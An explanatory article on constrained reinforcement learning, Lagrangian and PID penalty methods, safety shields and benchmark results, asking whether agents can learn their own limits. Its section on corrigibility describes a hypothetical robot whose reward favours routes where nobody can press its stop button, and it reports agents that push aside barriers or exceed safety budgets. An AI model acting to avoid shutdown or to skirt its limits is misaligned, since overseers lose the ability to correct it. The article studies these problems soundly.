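# Constrained reinforcement learning and safety shields as evidence on whether agents can learn their own limits

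## What would it mean for an agent to learn a limit on its own optimization?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program's designers attach to outcomes they like, such as a game won or a parcel delivered. Many tasks also have limits. For example, a robot should deliver parcels quickly without running people over. Engineers have two main ways of holding a reward-maximizing program to a limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, they train the program to keep some measured harm below a set amount. With a shield, or another kind of safety filter, they add a separate mechanism that replaces the program's unsafe actions before they take effect. Both methods bear on a wider dispute over whether capable AI systems can learn to respect limits, including letting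 people correct them or switch them off, or whether people must build such limits in.

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, so a good policy may give up some reward now for more later. Designers often shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. This kind of problem is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

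Because nobody tells the agent which action is right, it has to try actions, including bad ones, to learn what reward they bring. This makes training itself hazardous. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for research on safe learning, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training and could hit people working nearby. After training, engineers deploy the policy, often with learning switched off. A limit can therefore fail during training, while the agent is still learning what is dangerous, or after deployment, in a state that training never covered.

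### A delivery robot near a staircase

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its owners give it 100 points for each delivery and subtract one point for each second the trip takes. It can take two routes from the mail room to the offices: a 40-second route along the top of a staircase, or a 60-second route that avoids the stairs. On the short route, the robot falls down the stairs on five trips in a thousand. It earns nothing for those trips, and it may hit someone as it falls.

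The short route earns an average of 59.7 points a trip, and the long route earns 40. A robot that trains on these points will learn to go by the stairs, and better training will only make it do so more consistently. The learning has worked as it should. The owners care about falls, but a fall reduces the reward only through one lost delivery, which is far too little to change the route.

Now suppose the owners stick a line of yellow tape around the top of the stairs. If crossing the tape doesn't change the reward, it has no effect on which route earns the most. A light plastic barrier does have an effect, but not the one the owners intended. If pushing it aside takes three seconds and the detour takes twenty, the robot will be trained to push. A person would understand the barrier to mean "keep out", but the robot's reward includes only the three points lost to the delay. OpenAI saw a simpler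 version of this in its simulated tasks, where agents that maximized reward without any constraint often ran into the clutter around them.

### A penalty, a budget and a block

The owners could deduct points for each fall, but the robot would take the long route only if the penalty exceeded 3,940 points (the short route's 19.7-point advantage divided by the 0.005 chance of a fall). A 1,000-point penalty would change nothing. A 5,000-point penalty would work until the owners doubled all the rewards in a busy season, which would raise the break-even point to 7,880 and make the short route worth the risk again. OpenAI made the same point about a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving can become the profitable choice.

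With a budget, the designers set the amount of harm they will accept, say one fall per thousand trips, and the training procedure raises the penalty for falling until the robot meets that limit. This leaves the algorithm to find the exchange rate between speed and harm. Researchers call the measured harm the cost. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a decision problem with a reward to maximize and a cost to keep under budget.

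A budget for falls differs from a fine for each fall, as the staircase example shows. With one fall allowed per thousand trips, the best policy is to take the short route, by the stairs, on a random one in five trips and the long route on the rest, for about 43.9 points a trip. No fixed fine makes that mixture the only best policy. If the fine is below 3,940 points, the robot does best by always taking the short route, and if it is higher, by always taking the long one. At exactly 3,940 points, every mixture scores the same, even always taking the short route, which produces five times the permitted number of falls. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a similar two-state problem, where the best permitted policy must randomize, and concludes that merging the constraint into a single reward fails even with the ideal conversion factor. *Reward Is Enough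 for Convex MDPs* shows more broadly that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot, in general, express the goals in a class that includes constrained problems.

By accepting this mixture, the owners have also agreed to let the robot fall down the stairs an average of once in a thousand trips. Even a robot that keeps to this budget perfectly may fall three times in a bad week, because the budget caps an average over many runs. Engineers call this an expected-cost constraint. It may be good enough for scuffed walls, but for a person at the foot of the stairs the owners would presumably want a hard constraint, a limit that no single run may ever break. They could try to achieve this by setting the budget to zero, which in this building would simply mean taking the long route. In harder tasks, a zero budget can severely reduce performance. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement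 Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) warns that a bound of zero may lead to very poor reward, while too loose a cost limit may leave the agent unsafe as it learns.

A block takes the choice away from the robot. The owners fit a controller that checks every command to the wheels and substitutes a stop whenever the command would carry the robot over the edge. Doubling the robot's reward does not change what the controller does, and it works on the first day of training as well as the last. An important difference from the plastic barrier is that none of the robot's actions can move the controller. But it can fail if its builders didn't know enough, because it has to detect the edge and allow for how far the robot slides with a heavy parcel on a wet floor. OpenAI mentioned two crude blocks for the factory arm, a barrier around it and an automatic shutdown when a person comes close, but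 cautioned that simple physical measures will not always be possible for systems that work under a wider range of conditions.

### Three questions inside "learned or designed"

The phrase "learned or designed" conflates three separate questions: who states the limit, who works out which actions risk violating it, and who or what enforces it when the agent acts.

Stating a limit is harder than the staircase example suggests. Gu and colleagues collect several definitions of a safe agent from earlier research, and these would set different limits for the robot. Under one definition, people label certain states unsafe and the agent must never reach them, so someone has to think to label the stairs. Another requires that the agent can get from any state it visits to any other, which makes its errors reversible. This rules out the stairs for a wheeled robot even if nobody mentions them. But it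 would let the robot bump into people if its state description left them out.

Identifying which actions risk breaking the limit requires prediction. A sharp turn two meters from the edge may make a fall unavoidable before the robot reaches the edge. The owners can calculate which actions are dangerous from a model of the robot's speed and brakes, or the robot can learn this from experience during training. Finally, the policy itself can enforce the limit by tending to choose other actions, or a mechanism that can override the policy can enforce it.

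Limits on an agent are usually set or enforced at least partly from outside it. In the table, a shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. A learned filter uses a trained neural network to judge danger, but it still overrides the agent from outside.

| Arrangement | Who states the limit | Who works out which actions endanger it | What enforces it at the moment of action |
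|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | People, who choose what to fine and how heavily | Training | The trained policy |
| Budget on cost | People, who write the cost and the budget | Training | The trained policy |
| Shield | People, who write a formal rule | An algorithm, using a model that people supply | A mechanism outside the agent |
| Learned filter | People, who define what counts as danger | A trained neural network | A mechanism outside the agent |

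People state the limit in every row. Constrained reinforcement learning is the natural test case for the side of the dispute that favors learning, yet its users write the cost function and choose the budget before training begins. When it succeeds, it shows that training can discover which actions are dangerous and produce a policy that avoids them, but not that an agent would arrive at the limit unaided, so "learning alone" is too strong a name for the method. OpenAI listed learning costs from human preferences among its interests for future work, but people would still supply the standard, by judging examples instead of writing a formula.

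A robot has learned to stay off the stairs if training shaped its policy to avoid them and it would still avoid them with its safety controller turned off. Its safety record while the controller is running cannot show this, because a robot that avoids the stairs and one that drives at them and gets stopped will both finish the year without a fall. Turning the controller off is a better test but still incomplete, because the robot may have learned only to avoid the yellow tape that marks stairs, and may drive over the first staircase without it.

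*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) raises a general version of this worry, arguing that if an agent's input leaves out what its user intends and has authorized, training on inputs and outputs can instill only a surface correlate of safe action. The argument depends largely on that condition. A depth sensor registers the drop at the top of the stairs, so training can use that signal to teach a robot to stop there. But if the landing is off limits only on days when the cleaners are using it, and nothing in the robot's input records which days those are, more training will not help.

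### The bitter lesson and corrigibility

The history of AI gives one reason to favor learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge in the long run, and by a large margin. He described a recurring pattern in which researchers build what they know into a system, which helps for a while, but progress then levels off and a breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning instead. His examples are chess, where a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that designers should build in only methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves.

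Sutton would probably leave out a hand-written model of staircases and braking distances, though his examples are all contests of skill, in which a higher score is simply better, and he does not discuss safety. In chess and Go, people had written the rules, and programs had to follow them no matter how much computation they used. Computation replaced human knowledge of how to play well. On this reading, the lesson applies most directly to working out which actions are dangerous. It has much less bearing on who should state a limit or where the power to enforce it should lie.

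Others have drawn firmer conclusions, in both directions. *The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post, applies the idea to safety, arguing that safety methods should also improve as computing power grows. It discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a probabilistic oracle that would monitor an agent, so a method can scale with computation and still remain separate from the system it checks. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) favors designed limits. It compares training language models in good conduct to education, which reduces crime without ending it, and recommends permission controls because they work regardless of what happens inside the system. The comparison is suggestive, but it is no substitute for measuring how often each kind of limit fails.

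The stakes are highest for corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without interfering. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. *Human Control* (2023) has a shorter version, in which the agent follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

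If someone presses the delivery robot's stop button mid-trip, the robot loses the points for that delivery, so a reward that leaves out the button will favor, other things being equal, a route where nobody is close enough to press it. A robot on wheels can do little else about the button. Soares and colleagues were considering systems that could do much more, and they doubted that penalties or blocked channels would make such systems corrigible. Thorstad (2026), however, argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the case for thinking shutdown is so difficult still lacks important assumptions and evidence.

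## How does constrained reinforcement learning teach an agent to stay within a budget?

The delivery robot's owners could set a budget for falls and let the training procedure find the right penalty. Most constrained reinforcement learning methods search for that penalty. They differ in how far the agent exceeds the budget while it learns, and in whether its owners could deploy the final policy.

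### The problem in symbols

A CMDP has a reward R and a cost C at each step, a discount factor γ and a budget d. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the theory. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, put the problem in the form that most later work on learning agents uses. For a policy π, the expected return and the expected cost are

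J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …]

and the task is to find the policy with the largest J(π) among those for which J_C(π) ≤ d. The symbol E stands for an average over everything that chance decides: where the run starts, which actions the policy happens to pick and how the environment responds. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Some researchers write the constraint the other way up, as a second reward that must reach a threshold, which changes only the signs.

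When costs are discounted with γ = 0.99, harm at step 500 counts for less than one percent as much as the same harm at the start. Designers who care equally about both can instead add up the undiscounted costs of each run, as some of the experiments below do.

If there are few states and actions and the designers know how the environment behaves, a linear program will find the best policy exactly. Learning is needed when they don't know this or when there are too many states to list.

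Suppose a robot can do each job in a fast way, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or a slow way, with a reward of 4 and no cost. Its budget limits the average cost to 1 per job. If the robot does a fraction p of its jobs the fast way, its average reward is 4 + 6p and its average cost is 4p. To stay within the budget, p can be at most one quarter, so the best permitted policy earns an average reward of 5.5.

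### Putting a price on cost

To train a robot to do this, designers usually turn the constraint into a price. They form a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The objective subtracts λ for every unit of cost over the budget and adds λ for every unit under it. For any given λ, the term λd is the same whatever the robot does, so the robot only has to maximize R − λC, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) includes a diagram of this in which the CMDP looks like an unconstrained problem from the agent's side. The agent receives a reward with the deduction included, and the budget appears only in the rule that sets the deduction.

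In the example, a fast job is now worth 10 − 4λ and a slow one is worth 4. The two are equal when λ is 1.5. When λ is 1.4, a fast job is worth 4.4, so the robot always goes fast. Raising λ to 1.6 reduces that value to 3.6, and the robot always goes slowly.

To find the right price, the training procedure uses the fact that the largest value of L at any price is at least as high as the best reward within the budget. A policy that keeps to the budget loses nothing in L, and may gain a credit for what it leaves unspent. At a price of 1.4 the largest value is 5.8, and at 1.6 it is 5.6. At 1.5 it falls to its lowest point, 5.5, which is exactly what the best permitted policy earns. The procedure therefore looks for the price that makes this upper bound as low as possible. Moving downhill gives a simple rule:

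λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The penalty per unit of harm rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when the agent is under it. The step size η sets how quickly the penalty changes, and the floor at zero keeps it from becoming a reward for causing harm.

### One round of training, repeated

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, lay out the full loop. Each round goes as follows:

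1. The current policy acts in the environment for a while, and the training program records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates J_C from the recorded costs.
3. It compares this estimate with the budget and adjusts λ.
4. It updates two sets of predictions, one of future reward and one of future cost, which help it judge which actions led to what.
5. It changes the policy's parameters a little, in the direction that increases J − λJ_C. It divides this change by 1 + λ, so that a high price does not cause a wild jump.

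The table shows the two-speed robot over ten rounds, with a step size of 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the robot finds the best response to each new price before the next round begins.

| Round | Price | What the robot does | Average cost | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always fast | 4 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Always fast | 4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Always fast | 4 | +0.6 |
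| 4 | 1.8 | Always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | Always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Always fast | 4 | +0.6 |
| 7 | 2.0 | Always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | Always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 1.6 | Always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | Always fast | 4 | +0.6 |

The robot uses four times its budget in each of the first three rounds, because the penalty starts at zero and takes time to rise. From round 6 on, it repeats a four-round cycle forever, going fast in one round of each cycle. It then averages a reward of 5.5 per round and uses exactly its budget of 1, which is the best permitted result. But it doesn't follow the best permitted policy in any single round. Stopping training after round 9 produces a robot that never goes fast, while stopping after round 10 produces one that always does.

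After training, the policy normally runs without the penalty weight or the rest of the training program. Any limit it still keeps is one it learned, fitted to the penalties it met in training. Girstl and colleagues point out that if an obstacle then moves, the usual methods have to retrain the policy. Their method learns where the agent's actions will take it separately from the penalty at each place, so only the penalties need relearning. In a simulated maze with penalized squares, their agent adapted to a new layout of penalties after a few interactions. More conventional agents mix knowledge of the task and knowledge of the limit in the same network.

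### The right price does not pick out the right policy

In the example, the lowest upper bound and the best permitted reward are both 5.5, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero. In many optimization problems, the gap is larger than zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that it is zero in CMDPs under the mild conditions that the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

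Their proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any blend of two policies' shares, there is a policy that produces it. The robot, for example, can blend always going fast with always going slow by going fast a quarter of the time. Because blends are available, the best reward rises smoothly with the budget, without dents where using a price would fail to find the best policy. The robot's best reward is 4 + 1.5d for any budget d up to 4, so one more unit of budget adds 1.5 reward, which is why the right price is 1.5.

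The theorem covers policies of any form, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy, and grows in proportion to the approximation error. They conceded that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the average of the action and sometimes its spread. In their test, an agent had to cross a river by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, under a constraint to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. It learned to take the safe bridge. When they forced the agent to treat increasingly large blocks of the map alike, the gap grew until the agent could not learn a successful policy. A gap can also appear when the designers are unsure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained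 Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the constraint must hold across a range of possible transition probabilities, and the gap is positive unless that range shrinks to a single value.

Even when the gap is exactly zero, the problem shown in the table remains. At a price of 1.5, every mixture of fast and slow scores the same, just as every mixture of routes did at the break-even fine for falls. The four researchers who proved the zero-gap theorem returned to this problem two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). Their example is an agent that moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring posts, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. The best policy is to toss a coin at every step. If the reward is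 smaller at a post than at the base, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If the reward is highest at one post, the agent never leaves it. If the reward is the same at all three places, every policy is optimal, and the reward gives no information about which one to choose.

They expect ties like this to be common. For any fixed price, at least one best policy involves no randomness, while the best policy under a constraint often has to randomize. Both can be true only if several policies tie. Girstl and colleagues nevertheless write that Lagrangian training is "guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy" in the limit because the duality gap is zero. The monitoring problem is a counterexample. A zero gap means that some price gives the right total, which doesn't guarantee that training converges to the optimal policy.

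Designers who choose a penalty by hand face the same sharp threshold with less information. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) note in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed penalty weight is a Lagrange multiplier held constant. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot heavily violated the constraint, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

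### Steadying the price

The table exaggerates the swings because real training changes the policy only slightly in each round, but gradual changes don't remove them. Suppose p, the share of fast jobs, rises at a rate proportional to 6 − 4λ, the advantage of going fast under the current penalty λ. Suppose also that λ rises at a rate proportional to 4p − 1, the amount by which the agent exceeds its budget. Both stay fixed at the correct values, p = 0.25 and λ = 1.5, but from any other starting point they circle around those values without settling.

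Stooke and colleagues attribute the swings to the multiplier, which adds up all the excess cost so far, a method engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit and then pushes the cost too far down. In their experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, the multiplier and the cost oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, as this account predicts. Making the multiplier change faster shrank the swings, but it also made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward.

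Their remedy comes from the PID controller, a standard device in industrial control, and sets the price from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × present excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. In the two-speed example, the term for the present excess damps the oscillation. The penalty rises immediately when the robot goes fast too often, which slows the drift, and p settles at 0.25. A penalty that reacts to the robot's behavior can thus lead it to a mixture of speeds that no fixed penalty would single out. The accumulated term is still necessary, because without it the penalty would fall to zero as soon as the excess did, and the robot would speed up again. The last term responds only to increases in cost, and it raises the penalty even before the cost reaches the budget. Stooke and colleagues warn, however,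 that reacting to trends can itself cause instability.

Stooke and colleagues also addressed the problem that higher rewards make an old penalty too small. If all rewards increase tenfold, the right penalty does too, and a controller tuned for the old rewards takes much longer to reach it. They rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then went almost identically whether they divided the rewards by ten, left them alone or multiplied them by ten.

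A weakness of PID control is that someone must choose its three constants. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that good values for one task rarely carry over to another. Their method keeps a running estimate of disturbances to the cost, such as noise or a sudden change in the policy, and adjusts the penalty to compensate. It also starts with a target near the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it to the true budget. They report up to 74 percent fewer violations. But the gradual tightening deliberately lets the agent exceed the budget early on, which is reasonable in a simulator but much less so for a real robot among people.

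### Limiting each update

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every new policy within the budget, rather than adjust a penalty weight from round to round and wait for it to settle.

At each update the program has data only from the current policy, so it must estimate how a new policy would do, and these estimates are reliable only if the new policy behaves much like the old one. CPO therefore searches within a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most a small average amount δ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Within that region, it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. If no such policy exists, because an earlier update went wrong, CPO ignores reward for that step and only reduces cost. A cautious version of the two-speed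 robot would start by always going slow, go fast a little more often after each update, and stop increasing at one job in four, which uses the whole budget.

The guarantee that comes with this is approximate. After an exact update, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, that results from choosing actions by the new policy instead of the old. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term comes to about 1,400ε. If the new policy's choices raise expected cost by just 0.1 in some state, the formula allows the budget to be exceeded by 140. That is far too loose to reassure anyone standing near the robot. In practice CPO did much better than its bound, and in the simpler simulated tasks the cost stayed almost exactly at the limit. Achiam and colleagues still recommended a safety margin. They got one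 by adding to the cost a prediction of how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding "worst-case constraint violation" at each update. This means the highest average cost that the new policy could have, given the errors in the estimates. The cost of the worst single run can be much higher.

Simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better on the Safety Gym tasks. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts that these tasks exposed CPO's limits and led him and his collaborators to PID control instead.

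### Getting a policy that can be deployed

Many theoretical guarantees for Lagrangian training apply to an average over all the policies that training passed through. To rely on one, the owners would have to store all of those policies and draw one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call this dangerous because the chosen policy may break the constraint badly. For example, if each robot in a two-speed fleet received one policy from the repeating cycle and kept it, the fleet as a whole would meet its budget, but a quarter of the robots would run at four times the limit every day. Meeting the budget on average would not protect people working beside those robots. In practice, engineers deploy the last policy, which may exceed the budget depending on when training stopped.

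Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier part of the agent's state, so the agent learns in training how to act at every possible value. In deployment, a small piece of code keeps updating the multiplier from the costs that actually occur. The two-speed robot would repeat rounds 6 to 9 indefinitely. The multiplier records past overspending, and when it grows large enough, the agent changes its behavior. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the long-run average of a single endless run meets the constraint with probability one. In a test with four regions to patrol for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the time, all 100 simulated runs met every requirement. The agent learns only part of its limit, because it learns how to act at each multiplier value, but a rule that people wrote determines when it has spent too much, and that rule has to keep running.

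Lu and colleagues instead want a single final policy that works without the extra code, so they add a second penalty to the Lagrangian, which grows with the square of the excess cost. In the two-speed example, with this penalty at strength 1, a Lagrange multiplier of 1.5 no longer produces a tie, because only p = 0.25 gives the highest score. Errors in the multiplier also have less effect. The best share of fast jobs is 27.5 percent at 1.4 and 22.5 percent at 1.6, whereas with the plain Lagrangian it would drop from 100 percent to zero.

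Squaring works because it applies to the policy's average cost, which no single action determines. The reward for each action then depends on what the policy does elsewhere, so the method avoids the limits of fixed rewards. Lu and colleagues proved that the final policy comes within any chosen error of the best reward and of the constraint, but this can take a lot of computation. The number of policy updates in their guarantee grows with the inverse sixth power of the error, so halving the error takes up to 64 times as many. The proofs cover policies stored as a table and a simple class of parameterized policies. In experiments with neural networks, which the proofs don't cover, the method performed about as well as established ones.

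### What a budget on the average permits

All of these methods aim to keep the expected cost at or below the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 per run, and a robot completes 99 runs at no cost and one at a cost of 2,500. Its average cost is exactly 25, so it complies. A second robot that incurs a cost of 25 on every run also complies. If the two earn the same reward, a CMDP rates them equally, even if a cost of 2,500 means that somebody is badly hurt.

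Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. If the program estimates the first robot's cost from 30 runs at a time, about three batches in four will contain no disaster, so the measured cost is zero and the penalty per unit of cost falls. When a batch does contain one, the estimate jumps to more than 80 and the penalty rises sharply. The average may be right over a long enough period, but the training signal is poor for the most serious failures.

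Instead of constraining the average cost, some researchers use a chance constraint, which limits how often a run may exceed a threshold. For instance, it might require that no more than one run in a hundred cost more than 25. People often talk about risk this way. But a chance constraint only counts the runs that exceed the threshold, not how far they exceed it, so the robot with the single disaster passes, and would still pass if the disaster cost 2.5 million.

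Conditional value at risk does weigh them, because it is the average cost of the worst runs, say the worst five in a hundred. For the robot with the disaster this is 500, twenty times the budget, while for the steady robot it is 25. *TRC* (2023) builds this measure into a trust-region method like CPO. A limit on the average of the worst five percent is much stricter than a limit on the overall average, but an individual run can still exceed it.

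The strictest version requires the total cost to stay within the budget on every run, except for events of probability zero. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give aircraft landing as an example of a task that needs this. Their method adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and changes the objective to penalize running out. This turns the task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can work on, and the same policy can adapt to different budgets.

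An agent that tracks its budget can meet a strict limit with little loss of reward. If the two-speed robot works in runs of four jobs with a total budget of 4, it can do one job fast, which uses up the budget, and then do the other three slowly. It earns 22, or 5.5 per job, the same as under the average limit, but no run goes over budget. With only one job per run and a budget of 1, the strict limit rules out the fast way and the robot earns 4.

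This works because the robot knows before it starts how much of its budget a fast job will use. On the staircase, the route by the stairs usually uses none of the budget, but a single fall uses all of it. Tracking the remaining budget does not help there, because the robot gets no warning before the fall. Sootla and colleagues say that their approach "moves us closer" to constraints that hold with probability one. The modest wording is appropriate because the guarantee belongs to the ideal solution of the modified problem, which a trained network only approximates, and the network has to run out of budget during training to learn what that is like. Keeping a hard constraint from the first day requires something that can identify the dangerous action before the robot tries it.

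## How often do trained agents exceed their limits?

Without a safety filter, agents trained by these methods usually finish training close to their limit, and many finish slightly over it. They exceed it much more often while they are learning, and some stay within it only by giving up on the task. Nearly all these measurements come from simulators.

### Safety Gym

Researchers used to test each new method on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym as a common test. A simulated robot has to drive to a goal, press the right button or push a box into place while avoiding forbidden zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The robot is either a simple one that slides on a flat surface, a small car or a four-legged walker called Doggo. The three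 tasks, three robots and two levels of clutter make 18 tests, and the layout changes on every run.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, and each step on which the robot does something forbidden adds one to its cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25, so a robot could spend 2.5 percent of its time in forbidden zones or knocking into vases and still comply.

The study compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO, which tries to keep every update within the cost limit. Plain PPO went well over the limit. On average, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO reduced that excess by 97 and 98 percent, while CPO reduced it by only 41 percent and exceeded the limit on nearly every test. However, the Lagrangian agents earned only 24 and 33 percent of plain PPO's reward, compared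 with 78 percent for CPO.

These results contradicted the original CPO experiments, which Achiam had also led. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO, which they thought mattered more on these harder tasks. They had also left out the prediction of unsafe states that gave the original version a safety margin. The four-legged robot was the hardest case. It learned to walk and earned high rewards without a constraint, but the Lagrangian versions earned only 0 to 5 percent of plain PPO's reward.

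### Twenty-four settings in CRAX

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *CRAX*. Their simulator runs on a graphics processor, and they completed in two weeks experiments that they estimate would take almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The simulator has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 settings. In three of the tasks, a simple robot visits goals, circles a point or pushes a block among hazards. In two, a humanoid has to stay below a speed limit or a low ceiling. In the other three, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet down, a two-legged walker has to step around hazards, and an arm has to reach past them.

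In each setting, they trained every method ten times, for 500 million steps each time, and tested the finished policies over 128 runs. They called a method safe if its average cost was below 25, so a policy that does some harm on every run can still count as safe.

| Method | What it does about cost | Settings within budget | Settings with the best safe reward | Highest average cost in any setting |
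|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price on cost | 96% | 2 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each update, much as CPO does | 83% | 6 | 32.5 |
| PPO with PID control | Adjusts the price with a PID controller | 79% | 1 | 26.5 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty step by step while over budget | 71% | 8 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 | 36.3 |
| Fixed penalty | Subtracts cost from reward | 50% | 1 | 418.0 |
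| Sauté RL | Tracks the budget that remains | 25% | 1 | 480.5 |
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 | 1,244.7 |

Plain PPO's 12 percent comes from three settings where the most rewarding behavior it found happened to stay within the limit. PPO kept the limit there without being told about it, which is no evidence of learning, so those three settings are also weak evidence that the other methods learned their limits.

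The percentages make the better methods look worse than they are. The first five methods in the table exceeded the budget in 27 of their 120 results, but in 25 of those the average cost was 30 or less. The best permitted policy usually uses its whole budget, so a method that works as intended pushes the cost up to the budget of 25, where a tiny error can put it over. By contrast, when the fixed penalty exceeded the budget, its average cost ranged from 34 to 418, because the penalty stayed the same however far over budget the agent went.

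PPO-Lagrangian's 96 percent is partly due to caution. In the hardest version of the goal task, it earned a reward of 7.0 at an average cost of 18.8, while P3O earned 56.0 at a cost of 23.5. An owner who cared only about staying within budget would choose PPO-Lagrangian, but P3O also stayed within budget on that task and earned eight times the reward.

All of these agents received direct readings of their own movements and, where the task needed it, of the distance to hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four of the methods on small camera images, taken from the robot or from outside it. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, including plain PPO. On the other three, every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from direct readings, and even less from the outside view. The constrained agents also found it harder to stay within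 the budget, particularly with the outside view. A robot in an office would depend heavily on cameras, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well these methods would work there.

### Harm done while learning

Testing only the finished policy leaves out what the agent did during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended also reporting the cost rate, which is the total safety cost accumulated during training divided by the number of training steps. In their experiments, the Lagrangian agents' cost rate was about a quarter of plain PPO's, and CPO's was about two thirds of it.

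CRAX instead counts only the excess over the budget, averaged over training. On the easiest version of the humanoid's speed-limit task, all four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked this way ended within budget, but all except FOCOPS, which barely learned to run, had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. On the pushing and circling tasks, every method went noticeably over. PID control had a smaller excess than the plain Lagrangian method wherever either went over, as its designers intended.

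Ray and colleagues hoped that agents with a memory of past events or a model of their environment would need fewer unsafe experiences to learn what to avoid.

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the controller that estimates disturbances to the cost, report the highest figures for violations during training. In one of their tasks, a simulated car has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving objects. PPO with the classical Lagrangian method exceeded its limit in about 90 percent of training episodes, and its average cost was 84 against a limit of 25. With PID control, the share was still 85 percent. The new controller reduced it to about 50 percent and the average cost to 34.

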